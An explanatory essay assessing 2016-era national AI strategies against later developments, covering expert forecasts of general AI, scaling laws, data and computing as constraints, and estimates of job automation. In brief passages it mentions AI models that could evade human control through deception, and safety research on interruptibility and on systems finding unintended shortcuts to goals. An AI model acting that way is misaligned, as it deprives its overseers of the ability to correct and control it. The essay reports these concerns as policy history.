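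The sceptics either gave similar dates or gave none. In the extracts MIRI collected, the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery said that superhuman, broadly intelligent systems were decades away and might never come. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence told the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy that most researchers were sceptical about superintelligence. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, wanted doomsday scenarios left to novels and school debating clubs. Castro and New (2016), in *Comments to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy*, urged officials not to give in to "alarmist narratives" about AI as a threat to humanity's existence.

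DeepMind predicted more specifically in its submission that it would be several decades before AI could begin to take account of the social and cultural context people rely on when they make judgements. This prediction was wrong. By 2023, a user could paste an awkward exchange with a colleague into GPT-4 and get a sensible explanation of why one of them had taken offence. GPT-4 made mistakes, but the prediction was about when AI would begin to do this. The submission was also much more conservative than the forecast by DeepMind's co-founder.

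It would therefore be unfair to blame the council for failing to predict ChatGPT, or for reporting that most people expected a long wait. But it had also received an argument for treating the matter as fairly urgent even if every late date in the submissions was right. Critch pointed out that a new field of research takes a long time to build. If controlling a superhuman system might take decades of work, a government that expects such a system in 2045 has reason to start in 2016.

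### Whether the date mattered for policy

The National Science and Technology Council argued that the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" in the near to medium term whether or not fears about superintelligent AI were justified. It said the way to prepare for the distant risks was to work on the security, privacy and safety problems of existing systems and to invest in some longer-term research. It concluded that the fears should have little impact on current policy.

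The conclusion follows from the claim about policy no matter when human-level AI arrives, but the claim itself is plausible only if that is a long way off. Few people would say that a government should do the same things whether or not it expects machines to surpass people within five years. The argument therefore depends on the forecast, and it becomes weaker as experts move their estimates earlier.

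Even if human-level AI was decades away, several policies depended on whether the fears about it were justified, including how fast to advance AI. The council wanted more federal money for AI research, and it quoted Jason Furman, the president's chief economic adviser, whose biggest worry about AI was that there wasn't enough of it. More funding makes sense if the fears are mistaken, but if they are justified, faster progress leaves less time to solve the safety problems, and the mix of research matters as much as the total. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, told the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy that at least 5 percent of AI funding should go to safety and related work. Federal agencies spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015, so 5 percent would have been about $55 million. The council endorsed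 long-term research in its policy argument but didn't specify an amount.

Relations between developers are another example. Critch and the Future of Life Institute both warned that competitors who feared losing a race would cut corners on safety, and they wanted companies and countries to cooperate as AI became more powerful. OpenAI's submission to the same consultation warned that if other countries overtook the United States in AI, they could "out-smart us". The first warning gave governments a reason to seek agreements with rivals, while the second gave them a reason to try to outrun those rivals, though a government could attempt both.

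Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, suggested that governments might detect hidden, powerful AI systems by their use of energy, computer chips and network bandwidth. Governments had no reason to monitor spam filters or driverless cars this way. But in October 2023, President Biden ordered companies to tell the government when they trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. The order covered models that could pose serious security risks, such as those that could evade human control through deception. Britain set up an institute to test advanced models the following month. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, so the policy remained disputed, and a government's support for it depended on how seriously it took the risk.

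OpenAI expected AI eventually to make most people permanently unemployable, with some of the changes coming suddenly. It also wanted the government to have a plan ready, as it does for natural disasters. The council's argument didn't provide for such a plan, which would be largely wasted if AI only ever replaced particular tasks.

The best defence of the council is that it did more than its conclusion suggests. It supported research on longer-term capabilities and recommended that officials monitor progress towards general AI. MIRI, which had more reason than most to complain, called the recommendations on general AI reasonable. Nor were the worried groups asking for strict rules. The Future of Humanity Institute thought that regulating AI because of these concerns would be "extremely premature and undesirable", and Nate Soares of MIRI also advised against broad regulation. They mainly wanted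 technical research, and the Future of Humanity Institute listed four topics that it considered ready for funding:

- how to supervise a system when feedback on its behaviour is sparse
- how to make sure that people can interrupt it
- how to stop it from finding unintended shortcuts to its goal
- how to infer what people want from what they do

The council's premise was close to true for regulation in 2016, because almost nobody on either side wanted new laws aimed at general AI. It was less true for research budgets and relations between developers. It also became less true over the medium term, which the council did not define but which presumably includes 2023. However, some of the policies adopted by then also addressed nearer dangers, such as AI helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, so they are only partial evidence against the premise. The premise would have been safer if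 the council had said how long it should apply.

### How the experts' dates moved

Surveys before 2016 had given very different answers. In one of the earlier polls that Müller and Bostrom collected, 123 people at a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College were asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Fifty said it would take more than 50 years, and another fifty said it would never happen. In 2012, a different group answered an easier question with 2040.

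Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, tried to do better with three collaborators. They wrote to everyone who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 people answered. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) kept the term "high-level machine intelligence" but raised the standard to unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were to consider whether this was feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it.

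The median date for a 50 percent chance of human-level AI was 2057 in answers to the question most like those in earlier surveys, which had given dates from 2035 to 2050. AI Impacts found the later date surprising after several years of fast progress, though less so because this survey's definition was harder to meet. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the same survey, reports that 67 percent of respondents thought the field had moved faster in the second half of their careers, and 10 percent in the first half. The median career was six years long, so many respondents were comparing two parts of the deep learning boom.

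Grace and her collaborators repeated the survey in 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, and again in October 2023. The figures below combine answers from respondents who gave a year for each of several probabilities with answers from others who gave a probability for each of several years. The second method tends to produce later dates, which is why the 2016 figure is 2061 rather than 2057.

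| Survey | Replies | 50% chance that machines can do every task | 50% chance that machines can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

Survey respondents' forecast date for machines that could do every task hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, although GPT-3 had appeared. In the 2023 survey, little more than a year later, it moved 13 years earlier. That survey used the same definition but invited authors from six conferences and journals instead of two. The obvious explanation for the shift is that respondents had used ChatGPT and GPT-4 themselves. The 2023 respondents also gave a 10 percent chance that such machines would exist by 2027.

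The last column is a reason not to rely too heavily on any of these dates. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet respondents expected machines to be able to do every occupation about 70 years or more after they could do every task. Perhaps respondents interpreted "occupation" in different ways, or perhaps few of them had a settled view. Either way, the change in wording shifted their estimates much more than seven years of progress did.

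The 2016 survey also asked about narrower achievements, some of which can now be checked. The median respondent expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics exam for North American undergraduates, in about 2050. In November 2025 DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the previous year's exam, where the best human score was 90. But respondents also expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022, and no robot could do so by then. They misjudged which tasks would be hard as well as the pace of progress. Because some of their forecasts were too late and others too early, one can't correct a forecast for general AI simply by moving it earlier.

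Other forecasters have shortened their estimates more than the researchers have. On Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit predictions, the question on general AI requires a system to pass a long conversational test, do well in exams and programming, and assemble a model car. In 2020 the median forecast put such a system about 50 years away, and by December 2024 it had moved to 2031.

In a survey of researchers that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025, 76 percent of respondents still thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general AI. That view is compatible with general AI arriving early if someone finds a better approach, or if developers are already doing more than scaling.

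### Forecasts in late 2026

People who work on AI still disagreed about the date in late 2026, though much less widely than the council's footnote suggests they did in 2016. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026) reported that Demis Hassabis, another co-founder of DeepMind, expected general AI within two to three years, or by about 2029. Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, which is close to the council's definition. He has proposed a test in which a system is trained only on what people knew in 1911 and must then derive general relativity. Very few people could do that, so the test is much harder than anything the council had in mind.

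Legg uses a lower standard, "minimal AGI", by which he means roughly a system that can do the kinds of thinking that people typically can. Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026) reports his provisional estimate and his view that the chance is over 50 percent. His forecast has barely changed since 2011, while the rest of the field's forecasts have moved closer to his. This counts in his favour, but a single forecaster with a good record may also have been lucky, and both he and Hassabis helped found a company that is trying to build what they are predicting.

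Ege Erdil, a researcher, expected a longer wait, giving a median of 2040 for full automation in Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026). That is later than October 2036, when the council's forecast expires, but it does not clearly support the forecast, because full automation includes physical work and so demands more than general AI does. Erdil also gave about a 20 percent chance that, before 2029, AI would improve itself rapidly until it was better than any human expert. That probability is at the top of the intelligence analysts' range for "very unlikely", and it applies to an outcome well beyond the human level, more than seven years before the council's forecast expires.

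It is too early to judge the 20-year forecast, "at least decades", Obama's three to five decades, or the earliest expert date in the council's footnote, 2030. Hassabis and Legg could be wrong, as many confident people in this field have been. But the evidence now leans clearly against the official dates. Those dates may also prove correct but of little use, because a few persistent weaknesses could keep AI short of the council's definition until after October 2036, even if machines were doing most office work by then.

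## Data and public research as the drivers of progress

The National Science and Technology Council thought general AI was decades away, so it concentrated on improving narrow AI and had to judge what was holding AI back. Officials in several countries reached similar conclusions. They expected data, especially labelled data, to be the scarce input, so they thought a government could speed up progress by releasing its own data and persuading others to share theirs. They also expected companies to neglect long-term research, so the next important ideas would depend on public money. Both beliefs had good evidence behind them. But the largest advances of the next ten years came mostly from companies that trained huge models on text from the web, and their scarce input was computing power.

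### Plans to share data

In the White House report, the National Science and Technology Council recommended that federal agencies prioritize open training data. It suggested an "Open Data for AI" initiative to release a significant number of government data sets, and wanted the Department of Transportation to find ways for industry and researchers to share more data. The council was more emphatic in the research plan, writing that the benefits of AI would continue only to the extent that people developed training and testing resources and made them available, and that progress would suffer if a few organisations kept the valuable data sets to themselves. In January 2019 a new federal law required agencies to publish their data in machine-readable form by default.

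British advisers also put data first. The UK government's *Recommendations of the review* (2017) lists 18 proposals by Hall and Pesenti, beginning with three on data. The best known was for data trusts, which they described as "proven and trusted frameworks and agreements" for exchanging data. When a company wants to train a program on a hospital's scans, their lawyers normally have to work out privacy, ownership and payment from scratch. A data trust would give them terms that others had already tested. Hall and Pesenti also wanted publicly funded researchers to publish their data, and anyone with the right to read a published research paper to have the right to analyse it by computer.

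Villani went further and proposed treating data as a common good, because a handful of very large companies were getting most of the benefit from it. The state would act as a trusted third party while companies pooled their data, and could sometimes force them to open data of public interest. Each of his four sectors (health, ecology, transport and defence) would have a shared platform offering data, software and computing power to researchers, companies and public bodies. He also wanted public data on subjects such as weather, farming and energy to be open to all by 2019.

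China's State Council thought the country already had the data that other governments were trying to assemble. In DigiChina's translation, it listed massive data resources among China's advantages in AI. Hundreds of millions of Chinese people were using their phones to pay, shop and travel, and many Western commentators agreed that the resulting data would help China's companies.

These plans made sense if each task needed its own labelled data. Suppose a program needs 10,000 labelled examples and a person can label 200 an hour. One task then takes 50 hours, which is manageable for most companies. But a health service that wants programs for 1,000 kinds of scan needs 50,000 hours of labelling by radiologists. ImageNet, the collection used in the photograph-labelling competition, had taken nearly 49,000 online workers about two and a half years to label, for only one kind of task. More data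 also seemed to improve performance almost without limit. In 2017 researchers at Google trained networks on up to 300 million photographs and found that performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of photographs, so each tenfold increase produced a similar gain.

Data trusts never became important to AI. The Open Data Institute, a London non-profit, ran pilots in 2018 and 2019 on the illegal wildlife trade, food waste and city services, and commissioned a consultancy to assess the trusts' economic function. None of the pilots produced data that changed what AI could do. In January 2021, more than three years after the review and several months after GPT-3, the government's advisory AI Council was still asking for data trusts and more public-sector data, according to *The AI Council calls for a national AI strategy*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon.

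Britain's experience is also some evidence against the broader idea that a lack of open government data was the main constraint on AI progress. According to the UK government's *AI Sector Deal One Year On*, the country ranked joint first in 2017 for publishing and using such data. If AI developers had needed this data most, Britain should have gained a noticeable advantage over countries that published less. It did have DeepMind, but DeepMind's best-known programs had learned from board games and video games.

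### Five assumptions about the future

The National Science and Technology Council listed five assumptions about the future of AI in a single paragraph of the research plan.

| Assumption in the 2016 plan | Verdict | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI will continue to grow in sophistication and ubiquity, thanks to research spending by government and industry | Held | General language models, now in use worldwide, though industry paid for most of the progress |
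| AI will have a growing impact on society, including jobs, education, security and economic growth | Held | Wide use in offices, schools and armed forces, though the size of the effect on growth is still uncertain |
| Industry will invest more and more in AI | Held | Spending on a scale that nobody in government planned for |
| Industry will not invest enough in some important areas of research | Partly right | Companies paid for much of the long-term work, but stopped sharing a lot of it |
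| Demand for AI experts will grow and put pressure on the public and private workforce | Held | Very high salaries in industry and a drain of researchers from universities |

Most of these assumptions were safe, since few people in 2016 expected AI to become less capable or companies to lose interest in it. They still needed little correction in 2018, when MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government, told the council that the original plan was technically accurate.

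The workforce assumption deserves slightly more credit, because competition for researchers turned out to be severe and officials elsewhere also saw it coming. Villani reported that companies were hiring researchers away from French state laboratories every week, and he wanted to at least double starting salaries in public research. *Making Britain The Best Place in the World for AI Innovation*, a later paper from the think tank The Entrepreneurs Network, added that when prominent professors leave, their students learn less of the specialised knowledge that AI start-ups depend on. By 2025 Meta was reportedly offering some researchers packages worth more than $100 million.

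The assumption about neglected research mattered most for the federal budget, because it was the main argument for spending public money on AI at all.

### The research that companies were supposed to neglect

The National Science and Technology Council relied on a standard economic argument. Everyone can use the results of basic research, but only the company that does it pays for it, so companies do too little. The council cited studies suggesting that research spending was between a quarter and a half of the level that would be best for economic growth. Researchers had also told it that major advances in computer science took 15 years or more to get from the laboratory to industrial maturity, which is longer than most companies are willing to wait. The council traced the foundations of deep learning, for example, to the 1960s. It accepted that the private sector would be "the main engine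 of progress on AI", but thought companies were unlikely to invest in basic and long-term research.

When these strategies were written, companies were already investing in research with no immediate commercial return. Google's researchers published the transformer in 2017, when none of the company's products depended on it. DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014, worked on games for years and earned little from them. OpenAI began as a non-profit funded by technology investors and was training language models long before anyone had found a way to sell them. According to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, companies produced nearly 90 percent of the notable AI models of 2024.

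The economic argument fits an ordinary company better than it fits Google. A company with a billion users can use one improvement in language processing in its search engine, advertising and translation service, so it keeps an unusually large share of the benefit. Google could also wait for a return because its existing business was so profitable, and the wait was fairly short, about five and a half years from the transformer to ChatGPT.

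But the council was partly right that private research would not serve the public as well as public research does. Until about 2022, the leading companies published most of their important results, partly because the researchers they wanted to hire insisted on it. OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, however, did not disclose the model's size or the data and hardware used to train it. Spending on work that helps everyone but sells no products, such as independent testing of models, also remained small compared with spending on new models.

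Research on how language models improve as they grow gave companies another reason to invest, because it made the technical return easier to predict.

### The scaling laws

In January 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained many transformers of different sizes on different amounts of web text, and measured how well each predicted text it had not seen. Their measure was the average, per token, of the same −ln *p* penalty that training reduces. When neither data nor training time held a model back, its average penalty *L* depended on its number of adjustable connections *N* in a very regular way:

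*L* = (8.8 × 10¹³ ÷ *N*)⁰·⁰⁷⁶

For a model with a billion connections, the fraction in brackets is 88,000, and raising that to the power 0.076 gives about 2.38. A penalty of 2.38 corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 9 percent, in a list of some 50,000 possible tokens. The same calculation for other sizes gives the following:

| Connections | Average penalty | Typical probability given to the right token |
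|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2.83 | 5.9% |
| 1 billion | 2.38 | 9.3% |
| 10 billion | 1.99 | 13.6% |
| 100 billion | 1.67 | 18.7% |

Each tenfold increase in size multiplies the penalty by 10⁻⁰·⁰⁷⁶, or about 0.84, a reduction of 16 percent. The improvement is slow and requires ever larger increases in size, but it is dependable. Kaplan and colleagues found similar formulas for the amount of data and the amount of computation, and some of the trends held over a more than ten-millionfold range. The largest model they tested had about 1.5 billion connections, so the bottom two rows are extrapolations. GPT-3 came out four months later with 175 billion connections, and the trend continued with only small deviations.

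Using the formula, a company could train a few small models, draw a line through the results and estimate how well a model costing a hundred times as much would predict text. Research directors rarely have such good evidence to show to the people who control funding. But the formula doesn't predict which abilities a model will have. A fall in the penalty from 1.99 to 1.67 might or might not bring the ability to add three-digit numbers, and nobody could work out the value of a product from it.

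Kaplan and colleagues also concluded that developers with more computing power should use most of it to make their models larger. With ten times the computation, a model should be about 5.5 times larger and trained on only 1.8 times as much text. On this view, data was even less of a constraint than computing power, and for the next two years developers built very large models and trained most of them on roughly the same amount of text.

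Jordan Hoffmann, Sebastian Borgeaud, Arthur Mensch and colleagues at DeepMind corrected this in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models and concluded that size and data should grow at the same rate, so that ten times the computation would pay for a model about 3.2 times larger and 3.2 times as much text. They blamed the earlier result partly on a training setting that Kaplan and colleagues had not adjusted to the length of each run, which made short runs look worse than they needed to. One version of their own formula, where *D* is the number of tokens in the training text, is:

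*L* = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ *N*⁰·³⁴ + 410.7 ÷ *D*⁰·²⁸

The 1.69 is the part of the penalty that no model can remove, because even perfect prediction leaves some uncertainty about what a person will write next. The second term is the penalty for too small a model, and the third is the penalty for too little data.

DeepMind's largest language model at the time, Gopher, had 280 billion connections and had trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives 1.69 + 0.05 + 0.25, or 1.99, so most of the avoidable penalty came from a lack of data. Hoffmann and colleagues then trained Chinchilla with about the same amount of computation, but with 70 billion connections and 1.4 trillion tokens. That gives 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. Despite this small difference, Chinchilla answered 67.5 percent of questions correctly on a large multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, compared with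 60 percent for Gopher. Chinchilla was also much cheaper to run because it was a quarter of the size. The research group Epoch AI later found that the constants in the formula were somewhat off, but its own version supported the same balance of roughly 20 tokens of text for each connection.

| Model | Year | Connections | Training text (tokens) | Tokens per connection | Training computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
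| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 1.7 | 3 × 10²³ |
| Gopher | 2021 | 280 billion | 0.3 trillion | 1.1 | 5 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 6 × 10²³ |
| Llama 3.1 | 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 4 × 10²⁵ |

The last column uses the rule of thumb that training takes about six calculations per connection per token. Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model with about 120 times as much computation as GPT-3 and 50 times as much text. Data therefore mattered a great deal, but until about 2024 developers could get more of it cheaply, unlike computation.

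### From labelled data to chips

Most of GPT-3's training text came from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that a small American charity has collected since 2008 and gives away. In a sense this supports the strategies, because an open data set was crucial to a major advance in AI. But it differed from the data that governments were trying to release. It had no labels, it came from millions of websites in no particular order, and anyone in any country could download it.

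This also removed much of China's supposed advantage. Records of purchases and journeys are useful for recommending products or detecting fraud, but a model can't learn to translate or write software from them. It needs text, and Common Crawl has several times as many pages in English as in Chinese. Chinese companies still built excellent language models, and their main difficulty was chips rather than data.

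Developers came to use labelled data in the final stages of training, and in much smaller amounts, so a government could no longer do much to advance AI in general by labelling data for one task after another.

The strategies also recognized the role of computing power. The White House report named more powerful computers as one of three causes of AI's recent progress, and the National Science and Technology Council's research plan tied the revival of neural networks directly to better graphics chips. But the council expected access to be easy. It wrote that cloud services and free software let entrepreneurs solve problems in narrow fields without expensive hardware, and that barriers to entry were "extremely low" compared with many other areas of technology. This was true for a start-up detecting fraudulent log-ins, and it's still true for one that builds on somebody else's model, but it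 stopped being true for the companies that train the leading models. In March 2019, three months before the council updated its plan, OpenAI set up a profit-making arm because it expected to need billions of dollars, largely for computing. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI that July.

The UK government listed 18 proposals from the British advisers Hall and Pesenti. Only one was about computing, and it asked four public bodies to coordinate demand and negotiate for researchers. In February 2019 President Trump signed an order on AI, cited in the National Science and Technology Council's update of that year, that told federal agencies to improve access to computing resources as well as data.

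Villani saw more clearly than most that public institutes would have to compete with the "virtually unlimited resources" of the dominant companies. He proposed a supercomputer for AI researchers and their industrial partners, and access to a European cloud service. France soon built such a supercomputer, Jean Zay, near Paris. In 2022 an international group of researchers used about €3 million worth of computing time on it to train BLOOM, an open language model slightly larger than GPT-3. BLOOM was a success for public research, though it came two years after GPT-3. Unluckily, the group had begun training with only about two tokens per parameter, less than three weeks before Hoffmann and colleagues recommended ten times as many.

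France's health data platform shows how hard it was to treat data and computing separately. Villani wanted data policy to protect French and European sovereignty, and the government created the platform in 2019, largely as he had proposed. It then chose Microsoft to host the records because it judged that no French supplier could meet its requirements in time. That choice led to years of argument and legal challenges over whether American authorities might get access to French medical data.

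Ian Hogarth, a British investor, had foreseen much of this in 2018. According to the AI Now Institute's *AI Nationalisms* (2024), his essay that year predicted an arms race in which countries would compete over talent, computing power and data. He also asked whether Britain should buy DeepMind back from Google. That would have been expensive, but it was more relevant to the problem than further data sharing, because DeepMind had the researchers and Google had the chips.

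### How the sums compare

The strategies' budgets covered research, training and adoption, and few included a separate figure for computing, so they show only the scale of spending governments had in mind.

| Date | Spender | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | US federal agencies | $1.1 billion | One year of unclassified AI research |
| 2018 | French government | €1.5 billion | The national AI strategy to 2022 |
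| 2018 | UK government and industry | Almost £1 billion | The AI Sector Deal, over several years |
| 2025 | UK government | Up to £2 billion | Public computing to 2030 |
| 2025 | Private and foreign investors in France | €109 billion | Pledges over several years, mostly for data centres |
| 2025 | Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta | About $400 billion | One year of capital spending |

The four companies' capital spending in 2025 averaged about $1.1 billion a day, as much as the American government spent on unclassified AI research in all of 2015. The comparison is partly unfair, because capital spending buys buildings and chips that bring in revenue, while research grants pay for people and ideas. Some of the $400 billion also went on warehouses and ordinary cloud services. But even if only half of it went on AI, the gap would be far too large for differences in accounting to explain.

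The council estimated federal spending on AI research at $1.2 billion for 2016 and wanted it to rise steadily. It mentioned an analysis suggesting that doubling or tripling research spending across all fields would benefit the country. If Congress had tripled AI research spending at once, the total would have been $3.6 billion, enough to make a big difference to universities but less than one large data centre costs today.

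Britain's later plans focused much more on computing, though funding was unsteady. In August 2024 a new government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects, including an £800 million supercomputer in Edinburgh, because its predecessor had not set aside the money. In June 2025 it revived the Edinburgh machine with up to £750 million. A month later it opened Isambard-AI in Bristol, a £225 million supercomputer with more than 5,000 advanced Nvidia chips. It also published a plan to increase the public computing available for AI research twentyfold by 2030. The University of Edinburgh, which hosts the national supercomputer, has publicised a call for long-term funding to match the machine's official status as critical national infrastructure. American companies pledged a further £31 billion in September 2025, mostly for data centres and other AI infrastructure.

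France relied even more on private money. President Macron announced the €109 billion at a summit in Paris in February 2025. The largest part was a data-centre campus, for which the United Arab Emirates would provide €30 billion to €50 billion. A Canadian investment company promised another €20 billion. These are pledges, and such projects are often late or smaller than planned. For public research, France and its European partners ordered a new supercomputer, Alice Recoque, in November 2025. Its total cost is about €550 million, more than a third of the budget for the whole French AI strategy of 2018.

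American academics have also come to depend on industry. In January 2024 the National Science Foundation began a pilot programme to give them computing time and other resources, much of it from companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft. The council had seen federal agencies in 2016 as funding work that companies would not do, but by 2024 companies were donating the equipment that some of this work needed.

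### Where data is still scarce

The correction by Hoffmann and colleagues made data more important again, because larger models now needed much more text. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that people have written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, and that developers would probably run out of it between 2026 and 2032. At 20 tokens per connection, 300 trillion tokens is enough for a model with 15 trillion connections. Training it would take about 700 times as much computation as Llama 3.1, but the computation used for leading models has been growing several times over each year, so the limit may not be distant. Developers can partly get around it. Repeating the same text up to about four times works almost as well as finding new text, and reasoning models learn from problems that a computer can generate and check.

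Text is also no longer free to use. Hall and Pesenti wanted a right to analyse published research, but only "where that does not result in products that substitute for the original works". Authors and newspapers now argue over this point, since a chatbot's summary of an article may take readers away from it. In 2022 British ministers proposed letting anyone mine copyrighted works for any purpose, but dropped the idea after protests from musicians and publishers. A milder proposal in December 2024 met the same resistance. Villani had wanted a similar right in European law. The EU granted one in 2019, but copyright owners can opt out unless the use is for scientific research.

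Some data owners have managed to get AI companies to pay. Google reportedly agreed in 2024 to pay Reddit, a discussion site, about $60 million a year for its users' posts. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a claim by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. That sum is more than the American government's AI research budget ten years earlier. Other owners have refused access. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who audit training data, found in 2024 that more than a quarter of the most important sources in one widely used web collection prohibited AI companies' crawlers. Most of these sources had introduced the restriction within the previous year.

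Public data has been most valuable in science. DeepMind's AlphaFold learned from around 170,000 protein structures in a free archive that scientists had been filling since 1971, and in 2020 it predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments. Recreating the archive would cost about $17 billion, at the commonly quoted $100,000 per structure. DeepMind's weather model GraphCast learned from 39 years of records assembled by a government-funded European centre, and in 2023 it beat the centre's own main forecast on about 90 percent of the measures tested. Villani had asked for open data on weather, among other subjects, and the White House council had said that open data would help AI to address social problems. Both were right in these fields, where text from the web could not have replaced the records. The Open Data Institute still makes the general case, and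 in 2024 it asked Britain's new government to ensure broad access to high-quality data for AI, the International Accounting Bulletin reported.

The belief that data would be the scarce input was wrong for general language models, at least in their first few years, but right for problems where the data has to come from instruments, patients or experiments.

The belief in public research can be defended in a similar way. The US Office of Naval Research helped to pay for the 1986 paper that popularised backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks. The US Air Force supported early work on reinforcement learning at the University of Massachusetts, which AlphaGo and the reasoning models both built on. Canada paid Geoffrey Hinton and a small group of colleagues to study neural networks in the 2000s, when most of the field had given up on them, and Google hired Hinton and two of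 his students within months after they won the 2012 ImageNet challenge. A university laboratory in Montreal developed attention, the mechanism at the centre of the transformer, in 2014 with support from Canadian public funds. Google's researchers built the transformer around it three years later, so by then an idea could move from a university to a company in much less than the 15 years that the council had heard about.

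## Routine and low-paid work as the first to be automated

Governments had to work out which workers AI would affect and how to help them. Most expected AI to take over routine tasks, as computers had done for decades. In December 2016, White House economists estimated that 83 percent of jobs paying less than $20 an hour would come under pressure from automation, compared with 31 percent of jobs paying $20 to $40 and 4 percent of those paying more than $40.

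The reasoning came largely from history. Computers had replaced switchboard operators, filing clerks and travel agents, whose work followed predictable steps, and had made people who solved problems for a living more productive. The White House expected AI to continue this trend in "the decade ahead", which ends in December 2026. It recognized that technology can also have the opposite effect, as in the nineteenth century, when factory machines and less skilled workers replaced highly skilled artisans. But it based its near-term forecast on the more recent pattern.

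### How Frey and Osborne scored occupations

The wage figures come from scores in *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013). Carl Frey, an economist at Oxford, and Michael Osborne, a machine learning researcher there, wanted to know which American occupations computers could take over completely.

Frey and Osborne started with O*NET, a US government database that describes what people do in each occupation. Together with a group of machine learning researchers, they read the entries for 70 occupations. They labelled an occupation 1 if the best equipment of the day could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and 0 if it couldn't. They labelled only occupations they felt sure about.

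Next they described every occupation by nine O*NET ratings, which stood for three kinds of ability that machines lacked:

- perception and manipulation (finger dexterity, manual dexterity, work in cramped spaces)
- creative intelligence (originality, knowledge of the fine arts)
- social intelligence (perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, caring for others)

A program learned from the 70 labels how these ratings related to the experts' answers, and then applied what it had learned to all 702 occupations with usable data. For each one it estimated a number *f* and converted it into a probability:

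*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*⁻ᶠ)

An *f* of 0 gives 50 percent. Heavy-truck drivers scored 79 percent, an *f* of about 1.3, and mathematicians scored 4.7 percent, an *f* of about −3.

Frey and Osborne counted occupations as high risk if their estimated probability of automation was above 70 percent, and these made up 47 percent of American employment. They thought computers might be able to take over such jobs within a decade or two. They did not estimate how many jobs would disappear, since that would also depend on wages, equipment prices, regulation and public acceptance.

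Frey and Osborne tested their method by training the program on half of the labels and having it predict the other half, a hundred times over. Given one occupation labelled automatable and one labelled not automatable, the program ranked the automatable one higher about 89 percent of the time. This is a good result, but it only shows that the experts' labels were consistent with the ratings. The program would have scored just as well if all the experts had been wrong about creativity in the same way.

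### What the 83 percent measures

The White House wrote in its report that 83 percent of low-paid jobs would come under pressure. The title of the accompanying chart also refers to a share of jobs, but its axis is labelled "Median Probability of Automation". The president's adviser Jason Furman had shown the chart's three numbers in a talk eight days earlier, and his slides, *Is This Time Different?* (Furman 2016), labelled them as median probabilities and didn't mention a share. So 83 percent is almost certainly the automation probability of the median occupation in the low-paid group.

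The median score of a group of jobs can differ a lot from the share of those jobs that score above Frey and Osborne's 70 percent line. If five low-paid jobs have scores of 10, 20, 83, 84 and 85 percent, the median is 83 percent, but only three jobs are above the line. If the scores are 75, 80, 83, 90 and 95 percent, the median is the same and all five are above it.

Mistaking the medians for shares doesn't change the order of the three wage groups, but it makes the numbers look like a count of threatened jobs. The median of 31 percent means that the typical middle-paid occupation was probably safe, but someone who took it for a share would think that nearly a third of middle-paid jobs were in danger.

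### From 47 percent to 9

The White House also quoted a much lower estimate from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, 2016) objected that machines take over tasks, not whole occupations, and that people with the same job title do different things. It used a survey in which workers in 21 countries had described their own work.

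*The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016) first attached Frey and Osborne's automation risk scores to American workers in the OECD's survey of adult skills. It then estimated how the score varied with a worker's tasks, education and other characteristics, and used the result to predict a new score for each worker. Only 9 percent of American workers scored above 70 percent. The average for the 21 countries was also 9 percent, with Korea at 6 and Austria at 12.

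Individual tasks matter in estimating whether a job can be automated. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a 98 percent chance of automation, but only 24 percent of these clerks did their jobs without any group work or face-to-face contact. They gave retail salespeople a 92 percent chance, but only 4 percent of salespeople worked without either.

The lower estimate is probably closer to how firms use technology, but it isn't independent evidence about AI, because Arntz and colleagues began with Frey and Osborne's scores. If those scores were wrong about creative work, the new ones would be too. Part of the gap may also be statistical, since predictions of this kind usually fall closer to the average than the original values do, and fewer therefore exceed the 70 percent threshold.

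The share of jobs counted as vulnerable also depends on the threshold. The Economist's *A study finds nearly half of jobs are vulnerable to automation* describes a later OECD paper on 32 countries, which estimated that 14 percent of jobs had a more than 70 percent chance of being automated and a further 32 percent had a chance between 50 and 70 percent. A newspaper could therefore report 14 percent using the higher threshold or nearly half using the lower one.

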